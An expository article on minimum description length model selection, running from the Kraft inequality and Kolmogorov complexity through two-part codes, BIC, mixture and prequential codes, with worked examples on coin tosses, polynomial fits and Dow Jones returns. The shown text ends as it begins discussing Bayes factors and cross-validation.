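# Minimum description length model selection, from two-part codes to normalised maximum likelihood, and whether description length predicts generalisation

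## What does it mean to describe data with a model, and why might a short description matter?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a method of statistical inference for choosing among competing explanations of the same data. A statistician using MDL prefers the explanation that allows the data to be written in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to state the explanation itself. Jorma Rissanen, a Finnish information theorist at IBM, proposed the principle in 1978. It is mainly used for model selection, which means deciding how complex a model a limited number of observations can support.

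### Fitting and overfitting

Fitting curves to points is the standard example. Suppose that y equals x, but each measurement of y is randomly one unit too high or too low. Six measurements, at x = 1 to x = 6, are 2, 1, 4, 3, 4 and 7. We can fit a constant to these points, then a straight line, a parabola and so on up to the fifth degree, each time choosing the coefficients that minimise the average squared error. The table gives this error for each curve, along with the average squared error expected from the same curve on new measurements at the same six values of x.

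| Degree | Error on the six points | Error on new data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | 3.92 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.74 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Training error, the error on the points used for fitting, can never rise with the degree, because polynomials of higher degree include those of lower degree as special cases. A parabola with a leading coefficient of zero, for example, is a straight line. With six points, the training error reaches zero at degree five, because some polynomial of degree n − 1 or less passes through any n points with different x-values. The error on new data drops steeply from the constant to the line and then climbs, because the extra coefficients fit the random measurement errors in the six points. The higher-degree fits are even less accurate just outside the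 measured range. At x = 7, where the true value is 7, the fitted line gives 6.8 and the fifth-degree polynomial gives −14.

The last column is the generalisation gap, the error on new data minus the training error. *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2007) defines overfitting as choosing an overly complex model that fits the observed data very well but predicts future data very badly. Someone who has only the six points cannot fill in the third column, and choosing by the second column alone always selects the highest degree. MDL instead compares models by a length in bits, which can be computed from the available data.

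Here, a hypothesis is a single candidate, such as the polynomial 5x² + 4x + 3. A model is a family of candidates, such as all second-degree polynomials, with the coefficients as its parameters. Complexity is a property of the model. Grünwald (2004) notes in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that, strictly speaking, we should call the set of 100th-degree polynomials complex, rather than any one polynomial in it.

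### Code lengths and probabilities

A code assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to each item a sender might send. Suppose the symbols a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. The message 01011 can then be decoded only as abc. If c had the codeword 01 instead, the message 010 could be decoded as ab or ca, and the sender would need an extra mark to separate the symbols. The first code avoids this problem because it is a prefix code, which means that no codeword begins another. MDL uses only prefix codes. This restriction doesn't require longer codewords, because any code whose messages can be decoded unambiguously without separators can be replaced by a prefix code with the same codeword lengths.

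Short codewords are in limited supply. Imagine all infinite strings of bits. Half of them begin with 0, a quarter begin with 10, and in general a codeword of L bits takes up a share 2^(−L) of them. In a prefix code no string can begin with two different codewords, so the shares do not overlap and cannot add up to more than one:

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1, summing over all items x.

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, a prefix code exists for any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies the inequality, because one can hand out the shares from largest to smallest without running out of room.

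The inequality makes code lengths and probabilities interchangeable. The numbers 2^(−L(x)) are positive and add up to at most one, so they form a probability distribution once any remainder is assigned to an imaginary outcome that never occurs. Conversely, given a distribution p, a code can give each item x a codeword of −log2 p(x) bits, rounded up. Such a code exists because rounding up a length can only reduce 2^(−L(x)), so the lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality. Symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 get codewords of 1, 2 and 2 bits, as in the code for a, b and c above. Halving an item's probability adds one bit to its codeword. When an entire data set is treated as a single item, rounding adds less than one bit to the whole message, so writers on MDL ignore it and allow fractional lengths.

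One can use the code that corresponds to p without believing that p produced the data. Grünwald stresses this point because the generating distribution may be unknown or may not exist. If p did produce the data, the expected length of its code is the entropy of p, and Roos explains in *Minimum Description Length Principle* that no decodable code has a shorter expected length.

### Why most data cannot be shortened

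There are 2^n strings of n bits. If a code shortens some of them by at least k bits, their codewords have at most n − k bits. Only 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 2 bit strings are that short, so no code can shorten as many as one in 2^(k−1) of the n-bit strings by that much. (For prefix codes, the Kraft inequality improves this to at most one in 2^k.) For example, a code can save 21 bits or more on fewer than one string in a million, whatever the length of the strings.

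If the data are tosses of a fair coin, all 2^n strings are equally likely, so the fraction is also a probability. Saving 21 bits is therefore good reason to doubt that the data were patternless. This argument holds only if the code was chosen before the data were seen. Someone who has seen the data can always devise a code that gives the observed string the codeword 1, so the saving from such a code is not evidence of a pattern.

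Grünwald illustrates the range of cases with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line computer program can print it. The second comes from a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The third contains exactly four times as many 0s as 1s but looks otherwise disordered. Fewer than 2^7213 strings have that proportion, so one can describe the string by stating the proportion and then giving its position in an ordered list of all such strings. This takes about 7,213 bits plus a short preamble. The regularity is statistical, so it doesn't determine any individual bit, but always guessing 0 would be right 80% of the time.

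A short description is evidence of a pattern in the data already collected. Expecting the same pattern in new data requires the further assumption that the new data come from the same source. Grünwald acknowledges that MDL relies on this assumption, and adds that no method of inductive inference can work well if past and future data are unrelated.

### Shortest programs and shortest messages

In the most general code, any computer program counts as a description of its output. Ray Solomonoff set out this idea in a 1960 report, whose history Gács and Vitányi recount in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (2011). Solomonoff wanted a general theory of prediction and needed prior probabilities for Bayes's rule, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. He proposed a probability of 2^(−n) for a sequence whose shortest binary description has n digits. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive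 Inference, Part I* (1964), he developed the idea, using inputs to a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, as the descriptions.

Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at the same measure independently a few years after the 1960 report, while studying randomness and information, and Gregory Chaitin later discovered it too. The length of the shortest program that prints a sequence and then halts is now called Kolmogorov complexity, though Vitányi points out in *A General System for Machine Learning* that for Solomonoff it was a side product of the work on induction. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not grow with the data.

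No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every sequence. Suppose one could. Then a second program could use it to go through all bit strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string exists, by the counting argument. But the second program might be only a few thousand bits long, and it would print a string that no program of under a million bits can print. Running all the short programs to see what they print does not work either, because some never stop and no general method can tell those from the slow ones.

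Practical MDL therefore replaces general-purpose languages with narrower codes, in which one can always find the shortest description. These codes miss some regularities. A short program can generate the binary digits of π, but a code that looks only for an excess of 0s or 1s would barely shorten them. Accounts differ on how much Solomonoff influenced Rissanen. Gács and Vitányi report that Rissanen himself said MDL grew out of Solomonoff's work. Grünwald writes that Rissanen did not know that work at the time and drew on Kolmogorov's 1965 paper and on Akaike's criterion, an earlier model selection method that also came from information theory.

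Wallace and Boulton (1968) had already developed a practical method of this kind without drawing on Kolmogorov complexity. In *An information measure for classification*, they wanted an objective way to compare different classifications of the same things, based on lists of measurements. One of their test cases was six species of fur seals. They suggested choosing the classification that allows "the briefest recording of all the attribute information". The record first describes the classes, giving the typical value and spread of each measurement. It then names the class of each item and gives the item's measurements in a code suited to that class. Adding classes shortens the entries for individual items but lengthens the description of the classes, so minimising the total length limits the number of classes. The approach became known as minimum message length (MML).

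Minimum message length (MML) has a Bayesian aim. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. Taking minus the logarithm turns this product into a sum of two code lengths, one for the hypothesis and one for the data, so the most probable hypothesis has the shortest message. Wallace and Boulton drew this equivalence, treating the length of the class descriptions in their scheme as minus the logarithm of a prior probability. In MML as Wallace and co-workers later developed it, the prior expresses the statistician's own beliefs, and the code minimises the message length expected under those beliefs.

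Rissanen wanted to avoid relying on such beliefs or on the assumption that some distribution in the model had generated the data. Modern MDL therefore uses codes that minimise a worst case instead of an average. The excess for a data set is the number of bits the code needs beyond those needed by the hypothesis that fits best in hindsight. The chosen code is the one whose largest excess across all possible data sets is smallest. According to Grünwald, MML and MDL often lead to similar results in practice.

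### Ten tosses of a coin

Ten tosses of a coin, eight of them heads, are enough data to compare the different versions of MDL. A fair coin gives every sequence of ten tosses probability 2^(−10), so the code length is 10 bits, the same as writing the tosses out one by one.

The natural alternative is the biased-coin model, which has one parameter θ, the probability of heads. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis that gives the data probability θ^8 (1 − θ)^2, whatever the order of the tosses. We can also treat θ as a forecast, repeated before each toss. The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. With θ = 0.8, each head adds 0.32 bits of loss and each tail adds 2.32 bits, for a total of 7.22 bits over the ten tosses. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, this total is also the code length of the whole sequence under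 θ = 0.8. A hypothesis therefore compresses the data well exactly when it predicts them well under log loss.

The method of maximum likelihood picks the hypothesis that gives the data the highest probability, and hence the shortest code length. For the coin, this is the observed frequency, θ = 0.8; increasing θ to 0.9 raises the code length to 7.86 bits. For polynomials, we also assume that each measurement is the value on the curve plus Gaussian noise of a fixed spread. The code length is then a constant plus a multiple of the sum of squared errors, so maximum likelihood is the same as least squares. If the degree is unrestricted, it again selects the polynomial through all six points.

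The figure of 7.22 bits is also too low. A receiver who does not know that θ is 0.8 cannot decode the message, and the sender chose 0.8 only after seeing the tosses, which is a milder form of giving the observed string the codeword 1. The apparent saving over the fair coin is 2.78 bits, but even a fair coin produces eight or more heads in ten tosses about once in eighteen tries. The actual saving depends on how many bits it takes to tell the receiver about θ.

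## How did the first version of MDL choose between models?

The first version of MDL counts the bits that describe θ as part of the message. The sender uses a two-part code, which first states a hypothesis H and then gives the data D in the code that corresponds to H. The rule is to choose the hypothesis that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L stands for code length and L(D | H) is −log2 p(D | H). The selected model is the smallest one that contains the selected hypothesis.

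Rissanen (1978) proposed this rule for time series in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*. A time series model has real-valued coefficients and whole numbers that fix its structure, such as the number of past values used in each forecast. Minimising the total length estimates both, whereas maximum likelihood can estimate only the coefficients.

### How finely to state a parameter

A real number can have infinitely many digits, so the sender has to round θ. Suppose θ lies in an interval of length R, and the sender and receiver agree on a grid of values spaced s apart. The grid has about R/s values, so naming one takes about log2(R/s) bits. A finer grid makes this part of the message longer but shortens the data part, because it contains a value closer to the maximum likelihood estimate, θ̂.

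A second-order expansion around θ̂ gives the size of that effect. The code length of the data is at its minimum at θ̂, so its slope there is zero and the quadratic term comes first:

L(D | θ) ≈ L(D | θ̂) + nJ(θ − θ̂)² / (2 ln 2).

Here n is the number of observations and J is the curvature per observation, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from θ̂. The factor ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. The nearest grid value is at most s/2 from θ̂, so rounding adds at most nJs²/(8 ln 2) bits. The cost of using a parameter is therefore at most

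log2(R/s) + nJs² / (8 ln 2).

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = 2/√(nJ). With this step, rounding adds at most 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.72 bits, however large n is. Naming the grid value takes

log2(R/s) = ½ log2 n + log2(R√J / 2)

bits, and only the first term grows with n. The same reasoning for k parameters gives a total of (k/2) log2 n bits plus a constant. Dropping the constant leaves the criterion

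−log2 p(D | θ̂) + (k/2) log2 n.

Halving the step would add one bit per parameter and save at most 0.54. Doubling it would save one bit but could add 2.16. The best step is about twice the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. In *Model Selection and the Principle of Minimum Description Length*, Hansen and Yu explain the intuition for steps of order 1/√n, which is that digits finer than the estimation error are not worth sending. A hundred times as many observations justify one more decimal digit, or 3.3 bits, per parameter.

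According to Lanterman's *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen* (2000), Rissanen chose the step in 1978 by minimising the average extra code length from rounding, as Wallace and Boulton had done. In 1983 he switched to the largest extra code length, which requires no assumption about where θ̂ falls between grid values. The average version gives a step of about 3.5/√(nJ), so the choice affects only the constant.

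The table uses the six points from the curve-fitting example. It assumes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one and leaves out a constant that is the same for every degree.

| Degree | Parameters | Lack of fit (bits) | (k/2) log2 6 (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15.51 | 1.29 | 16.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.29 | 2.58 | 6.87 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.05 | 3.88 | 6.93 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.79 | 5.17 | 7.96 |
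| 4 | 5 | 1.15 | 6.46 | 7.61 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.00 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

The criterion selects the straight line, which also had the smallest error on new data. But the line's score is only 0.06 bits better than the parabola's, and the derivation dropped constants much larger than that.

In general, a better code could not avoid the penalty. In *Universal Coding, Information, Prediction, and Estimation*, Rissanen (1984) sharpened a lower bound on the average length of codes that must work for every distribution in a model, and showed that the MDL estimates attain it. For well-behaved models with k parameters, the bound is roughly (k/2) log2 n bits above the code length under the true distribution.

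### The same penalty from a Bayesian argument

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, reached the same penalty in the same year without using codes. Schwarz's rule chooses the model with the largest value of log M − ½k log n, where M is the highest likelihood the model reaches on the data. Statisticians now call this the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). It is the same as the two-part criterion above, except for the sign and the base of the logarithm.

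Schwarz assigned a prior probability to each model and a prior density to the parameters within it. The probability of the data under a model is the average of the likelihood over all its parameter values, weighted by that density. With many observations, the likelihood is high only in a small region around θ̂, and the region's width shrinks like 1/√n in each of the k directions. The average is therefore roughly M times n^(−k/2), and taking the logarithm gives Schwarz's formula. Schwarz left out the other terms, including those that depend on the priors, because they stay bounded as n grows.

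Both derivations depend on the size of the region of parameter space that fits the data almost as well as θ̂ does. A smaller region takes more bits to locate in the two-part code and receives a smaller share of the prior probability in the Bayesian calculation.

Schwarz assumed that one of the models is true and that there is a fixed penalty for guessing the wrong one, but Rissanen's code needs neither assumption. Schwarz also averaged over parameter values, while a two-part code commits to one. Lanterman's formulas imply that committing to one value makes the code about one bit longer per parameter when rounding is at its worst. Lanterman also cautions against reading the code for parameters as a prior distribution, because the best grid step depends on J, which depends on the data, and a prior is supposed to be settled before the data arrive.

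Akaike's earlier criterion subtracts k where Schwarz's subtracts ½k log n, with natural logarithms in both, so Schwarz's penalty is larger from eight observations onwards. Both derivations of the ½ log n term require the likelihood to have a single smooth peak inside the parameter range. After ten heads in ten tosses, for instance, θ̂ is 1, which is at the end of the range, so the expansion fails.

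### Coding whole numbers of unknown size

The sender also has to state whole numbers, such as the degree of a polynomial, that may have no upper limit. A code with codewords of equal length can cover only finitely many numbers, but Grünwald describes a simple prefix code that covers every positive whole number. To send 5, the sender writes three 0s and then a 1, from which the receiver learns that the number lies between 1 and 2³ = 8. Three more bits pick out 5 from these eight numbers, giving 0001100. A number m takes about 2 log2 m + 1 bits, half of them used to give the size of the number.

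Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, reduced the cost of the announcement. The size is itself a whole number, so the sender can state it in binary after announcing its size in turn, and so on until the numbers become trivial. The resulting length is

log2 m + log2 log2 m + log2 log2 log2 m + … + 1.52 bits,

where the sum includes only the positive terms. One million takes 29 bits, compared with 41 in the simple code.

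The same code handles parameters that have no natural range. Rissanen divided the rounded value by its precision, so that 3.7 stated to the nearest 0.1 becomes the integer 37. The code length then depends on where zero lies on the scale. To the nearest degree, the same temperature is 20 in Celsius and 293 in kelvin, and 293 takes almost six bits more to encode. Lanterman considers the scheme most natural where zero has a special meaning, as when setting a coefficient to zero gives a simpler model.

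### Choosing the order of a Markov chain

In a Markov chain of order k, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the k symbols before it. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, the order 0 chain is the biased coin. The order 1 chain has two parameters, the probability of a 1 after a 0 and the probability of a 1 after a 1. Each increase in order doubles the number of parameters, so a chain of order k has 2^k.

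Hansen and Yu coded 6,429 ups and downs derived from the Dow Jones index of American share prices between 1962 and 1988. They recorded a 1 when a day's return, the change in the logarithm of the index, was higher than the previous day's, and a 0 otherwise. There were 3,181 ups. Listing the sequence directly takes 6,429 bits. With Grünwald's code for Markov chains, a two-part message has these steps:

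1. State the order. The simple integer code begins at 1, so the sender codes the order plus one. This takes 1 bit for order 0 and 3 bits for order 1.
2. State the probabilities. The best-fitting ones are observed frequencies, which the receiver can work out from 2^k counts. Each count lies between 0 and n, so it takes log2(n + 1) = 12.65 bits if the receiver already knows n.
3. Send the sequence, using −log2 of the stated probability for each symbol.

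| Order | Order (bits) | Probabilities (bits) | Sequence (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13 | 6,428 | 6,442 |
| 1 | 3 | 25 | about 6,170 | about 6,198 |

The 6,170 figure is an estimate. Hansen and Yu report 6,181 bits for order 1, using a code that learns the probabilities as it encodes the data, and the learning accounts for roughly 11 of those bits.

The coin model saves one bit on the sequence but takes 14 to describe, so its total code is longer than the plain list. The first-order chain saves about 230 bits. By the counting argument, the chance of saving even 200 bits on tosses of a fair coin is at most 2^(−200). The pattern comes largely from how Hansen and Yu defined an up. An unusually high return makes an up likely that day and a down likely the next, so the shorter code does not mean anyone could have predicted share prices.

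A second-order chain has four probabilities, so it would be selected only if it shortened the sequence part by at least another 26 bits. At order nine, the 512 probabilities alone would take 6,477 bits, more than the plain list. This code states the probabilities more precisely than necessary, because it distinguishes frequencies about 1/n apart when steps of order 1/√n are enough. The coarser grid would roughly halve the bits needed for the probabilities and make higher orders easier to select.

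Hansen and Yu also coded the ups and downs of the index's volatility, a running measure of the size of its daily moves. Only 31% of the changes in volatility were ups. The two-part coin code took 5,789 bits, which saved 10%, and modelling dependence between successive days saved almost nothing more.

### Why the method is called crude

A few bits more or less per parameter can change which model wins on the ten coin tosses with eight heads, though not which of the two orders wins on the Dow Jones returns. The fair coin needs 10 bits. The number of heads in ten tosses can be anything from 0 to 10, so the code based on counts has eleven values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The message takes log2 11 + 7.22 = 10.68 bits, and the fair coin wins. If the sender and receiver had instead agreed on the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the message would take log2 3 + 7.22 = 8.80 bits, and the biased coin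 would win.

The tosses and the best-fitting hypothesis are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on a code that the user invented. As with any code, the user has to fix the grid before seeing the tosses, and the rule doesn't specify which grid to use. Someone who suspected a bias towards tails might have chosen 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, and the message would then take 11.58 bits.

The formula (k/2) log2 n doesn't show this choice, but the result still depends on it. For the coin, the formula gives 7.22 + ½ log2 10 = 8.88 bits, so the biased coin wins clearly. With the dropped constants restored, including the largest possible rounding penalty, the total is 9.92 bits and the lead almost disappears. The polynomials are just as sensitive, since doubling the range allowed for each coefficient adds one bit per coefficient, many times the difference between the line and the parabola.

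Grünwald introduced the name "crude MDL" for teaching purposes, to stress the lack of a single principle for designing these codes. The name best fits early practical work, in which researchers used whatever code for hypotheses seemed reasonable. In his 1978 and 1983 papers, Rissanen was already looking for a code that would keep the total length small in the worst case.

More data make the choice of code less important. If the codes are fixed in advance, switching from one to another changes the comparison between two hypotheses by a fixed number of bits, but the difference in fit grows in proportion to n. If 80% of tosses are heads, θ = 0.8 saves 0.278 bits per toss over the fair coin. After about thirteen tosses, the total saving exceeds the 3.46 bits needed to specify a value on the eleven-value grid. After 1,000 tosses the saving is 278 bits, and the two grids still differ by only 1.87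 bits.

Grünwald states a general result of this kind, which holds for Markov chains and many other models. If the code gives the true distribution a codeword of finite length, two-part MDL will select that distribution, with probability one, in all samples above some size. BIC has a similar large-sample guarantee for the choice of model. The result requires the same code at every sample size. Otherwise the user could adopt, for each n, an equal-length code for chains so detailed that one of them reproduces any given sequence of n symbols exactly. L(H) would then be the same for every hypothesis, and the rule would reduce to maximum likelihood. (Grids with steps of order 1/√n also change with n, but they avoid this problem because each extra parameter still adds about ½ log2 n bits.)

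The guarantee doesn't specify a sample size, because the number of observations needed depends on the code and on the unknown truth. If a code uses 1,000 more bits to describe the true hypothesis than a rival that fits worse by 0.01 bits per observation, the true hypothesis gives the shorter total description only after about 100,000 observations. The guarantee does not apply if the code has no codeword for the truth. With the grid of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, MDL detected a bias in ten tosses, but it will never detect the bias of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, because 0.5 fits such data better than 0.8 does. With the eleven-value grid, MDL missed the bias in ten tosses but would detect that of the 60% coin after about 120.

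The problem grows with the number of parameters, because each one adds the arbitrary constant again. For a model with 20 parameters and 100 observations, the penalty (k/2) log2 n is 66 bits. Making each parameter's range ten times as wide also adds 66 bits, so the choice of ranges can matter as much as the entire penalty. Rissanen's worst-case approach would settle such choices in principle, but it requires a cumbersome division of the parameter space into cells. From 1984 he turned to one-part codes, which encode the data without first stating a hypothesis.

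## What replaced the two-part code?

Two-part codes waste bits even when the grid of parameter values is sensible. In the message for ten tosses with eight heads, the sender first names θ = 0.8 from the eleven-value grid. The receiver knows that the sender always names the best-fitting value, so the receiver can infer from this part that exactly eight tosses were heads. The second part then uses the code for θ = 0.8, which has a codeword for every sequence of ten tosses. After naming 0.8, the sender never uses the codewords for sequences with any other number of heads, such as three.

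A better message states the number of heads and then which of the 45 possible arrangements occurred. It takes log2 11 + log2 45 = 8.95 bits instead of 10.68. The 1.73 bits saved equal −log2 0.302, where 0.302 is the chance of exactly eight heads in ten tosses when θ = 0.8. The two messages are equally long for ten heads or ten tails, and the new one is shorter in every other case. Grünwald calls a code incomplete when another code is sometimes shorter and never longer, and finds it strange to base a principle of minimum description length on incomplete codes.

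We can measure the waste with the Kraft inequality. A codeword of length L takes a share 2^(−L), and the shares in a prefix code can add up to as much as one. The codewords that the two-part sender uses for the 1,024 sequences have shares that add up to only 0.42. Grünwald and Roos (2019) show in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that two-part codes in general leave part of the total unused.

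### Universal codes and regret

Stating the count first works for the coin because the count holds all the information in the tosses about θ. Many models have no such short summary, so Rissanen needed a more general way to build one-part codes. He also needed a standard for judging them. That standard is regret, the number of extra bits a code needs compared with the best-fitting hypothesis in the model:

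regret = L(D) − [−log2 p(D | θ̂)].

The best-fitting hypothesis encodes the coin data in 7.22 bits. The two-part code has a regret of 3.46 bits, and the code that sends the count and the arrangement has a regret of 1.73 bits.

No code can have zero regret on all data. For a single toss, θ = 1 encodes a head in 0 bits and θ = 0 encodes a tail in 0 bits, but no single code can do both, because it has to distinguish the two outcomes. A code is universal for a model if its regret per observation shrinks towards zero as the data grow, whatever the data are. Two-part codes meet this standard too. If M hypotheses have codewords of equal length, the regret is log2 M bits at every sample size, or (log2 M)/n bits per observation for n observations.

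*The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) compares codes with the best-fitting hypothesis partly because anyone can compute that hypothesis's code length from the data. Computing the code length under the true distribution would require knowing that distribution.

### Averaging over the hypotheses

One way to avoid naming a hypothesis is to use all of them at once. A Bayesian mixture code gives the data the probability

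p(D) = Σ w(θ) p(D | θ),

where the weights w(θ) are a prior distribution over the hypotheses. For a continuous parameter, an integral replaces the sum. The code length is −log2 p(D), as for any other distribution. Rissanen brought these codes into MDL in 1987.

Grünwald shows that a mixture code is never longer than the corresponding two-part code. A two-part code that uses −log2 w(θ) bits to name θ has a total length of −log2 [w(θ) p(D | θ)] for the θ it picks. The mixture code's length is −log2 of the sum of w(θ) p(D | θ) over all θ. That sum includes the two-part code's product, and none of its other terms are negative. If two or more hypotheses could have produced the data, the mixture code is strictly shorter.

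With equal weights on the eleven grid values, the mixture encodes the ten tosses in 9.09 bits, compared with 10.68 for the two-part code. The gain comes from values such as 0.7 and 0.9, which fit the tosses almost as well as 0.8 does. The two-part code reserves a separate codeword for the same tosses under each value but uses only one of them. The mixture adds the weighted probabilities that all the values give the tosses, so it needs only a single, shorter codeword.

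If the prior is instead uniform from 0 to 1, the length is 8.95 bits, exactly the same as for sending the count and the arrangement. The lengths match because a uniform prior makes all eleven counts equally likely, and all arrangements with the same count are equally likely too.

The sender still has to choose a prior. For large samples and well-behaved models, the regret is (k/2) log2 n plus a constant, and doubling the prior density near θ̂ lowers that constant by about one bit. A density must integrate to one, so raising it in one place means lowering it elsewhere. Barron and colleagues show that the mixture minimises average regret if θ is drawn from the prior, but Rissanen did not want to assume that.

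### Forecasting as coding

Another one-part code encodes each item using a forecast based on the items before it. Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid arrived at this idea independently in 1984. Dawid called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential".

The sender uses a rule to forecast each toss from the earlier ones, then encodes the toss with the code that corresponds to the forecast. The receiver has already decoded the earlier tosses, so it can apply the same rule and decode the next toss. The message contains no parameter values.

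The total length of such a message is the sum of the log losses of the forecasts. Every distribution p over sequences satisfies the chain rule of probability,

p(x1, …, xn) = p(x1) · p(x2 | x1) · … · p(xn | x1, …, xn−1),

because each factor is the probability of a sequence divided by the probability of the same sequence without its last item, and all the intermediate terms cancel. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

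−log2 p(x1, …, xn) = Σ −log2 p(xi | x1, …, xi−1).

The left side is a code length and the right side is a total log loss, so every distribution over sequences, and hence every code, gives a forecasting strategy.

Conversely, any rule that turns past observations into probabilities for the next one corresponds to a code. The rule assigns each sequence of length n the product of the probabilities it gives to the sequence's items. Summing these products over the last item leaves the products for sequences of length n − 1, because the last forecast's probabilities add up to one. Repeating this step n times shows that the products for all sequences of length n add up to exactly one. They therefore form a probability distribution, and a code with the corresponding lengths exists. This holds even if the forecasts are inaccurate or the rule doesn't come from a statistical model.

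The most obvious rule for a coin is to forecast heads with the frequency observed so far. It fails badly. After two heads it gives tails a probability of zero, and if a tail follows, the code length is infinite. A small change solves the problem:

probability of heads = (heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1).

This is the observed frequency after adding half a head and half a tail to the data. The table applies it to one possible order of the ten tosses.

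| Toss | Outcome | Forecast for heads | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | head | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 2 | head | 0.750 | 0.42 |
| 3 | tail | 0.833 | 2.58 |
| 4 | head | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| 5 | head | 0.700 | 0.51 |
| 6 | head | 0.750 | 0.42 |
| 7 | tail | 0.786 | 2.22 |
| 8 | head | 0.688 | 0.54 |
| 9 | head | 0.722 | 0.47 |
| 10 | head | 0.750 | 0.42 |

The total is 9.26 bits. A different order would change the individual losses but not their sum, because the denominators are always 1 to 10 and the numerators are always ½, 1½, and so on up to 7½ for the heads, and ½ and 1½ for the tails.

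A Bayesian mixture also gives these forecasts. Its prior has a density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which is lowest at θ = ½ and rises steeply towards 0 and 1. Harold Jeffreys proposed priors of this type in 1946 for cases without useful prior knowledge. Under this prior, a sequence with h heads and t tails has a probability proportional to the integral of θ^(h−½) (1 − θ)^(t−½). Dividing the integral for h + 1 heads by the one for h heads gives the forecasting rule, (h + ½)/(h + t + 1). The same calculation with a uniform prior gives (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), which Laplace recommended.

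Jeffreys' prior does slightly worse than the uniform prior on eight heads, but its regret varies less with the number of heads:

| Heads in ten tosses | Two-part code, eleven values | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.46 | 1.44 | 2.02 |
| 8 | 3.46 | 1.73 | 2.04 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

When every toss is heads, the gap in regret between the two priors widens with more data. After 1,000 tosses, the regret is 9.97 bits with the uniform prior and 5.81 bits with Jeffreys' prior.

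### The cost of learning a parameter

A prequential message contains no parameter values, but each parameter still lengthens it by about ½ log2 n bits, the same penalty as in the two-part code. Barron and colleagues trace this penalty to errors in the forecasts. After i observations, a good estimate of θ has an average squared error of about 1/(iJ), where J is the curvature that determined the grid step in the two-part code. An error of size e adds about Je²/(2 ln 2) bits per observation, so encoding the next observation takes about 1/(2i ln 2) more bits than it would if θ were known. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows like ln n, so the extra bits add up to about ½ log2 n. The extra bits due to learning in Hansen and Yu's code for the Dow Jones returns arose in this way.

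For most models, a mixture and a rule that plugs the current estimate into the model give different forecasts. Grünwald and Roos note that the two match exactly for the coin and for models with more than two outcomes, such as dice, but rarely otherwise. Plug-in forecasts are often much easier to compute, but their theoretical support is weaker. According to Grünwald, the general proofs that plug-in forecasts have regret of (k/2) log2 n plus a constant assume that some distribution in the model produced the data, while the corresponding result for mixtures also covers many cases in which none did.

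The six points from the curve-fitting example show how much the two can differ. Suppose the sender transmits the first three points in the same way for every model, then forecasts the fourth, fifth and sixth in turn. The plug-in code fits a curve to the earlier points by least squares and assumes noise with a standard deviation of one around it. The mixture code starts from a flat prior, which gives all coefficient values the same weight. This prior has an infinite total, so it is not a distribution, but Grünwald and Roos explain that it can be used if a few initial observations turn it into one. Three points are enough to do this for a parabola. The table gives the code lengths for the last three points, leaving out a constant that is the same in every case.

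| Degree | Plug-in (bits) | Mixture (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.67 | 12.64 |
| 1 | 5.44 | 4.43 |
| 2 | 50.32 | 8.02 |

Both codes select the straight line by a much wider margin than the two-part criterion's 0.06 bits. The parabola through the first three points reaches 11 at x = 4, where the measurement was 3. The plug-in code uses this parabola as if it were certain, so this one forecast adds 46 bits to the code length. The mixture averages over the many other parabolas that pass close to the same three points. Its forecast is also centred on 11, but with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the miss adds only 4.5 bits.

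The plug-in length also depends on the order of the data. If the sender starts with the three rightmost points and works to the left, the line's plug-in length rises to 11.07 bits, and its advantage over the constant falls from 9.2 bits to 0.4. Under the mixture code, the line is still more than 2 bits shorter than the constant. The mixture lengths change only because different points now serve as the starting data.

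### Bayes factors and cross-validation

Bayesian statisticians often compare two models by their Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that the two mixtures assign to the data. Its logarithm is the difference between the two mixture code lengths, so choosing the shorter code means choosing the model with the larger mixture probability. The data take 9.26 bits to encode under the biased coin with Jeffreys' prior and 10 bits under the fair coin, so the Bayes factor is 1.7 in favour of bias, which is weak evidence. With the eleven-value two-part code, the fair coin gave the shorter description.

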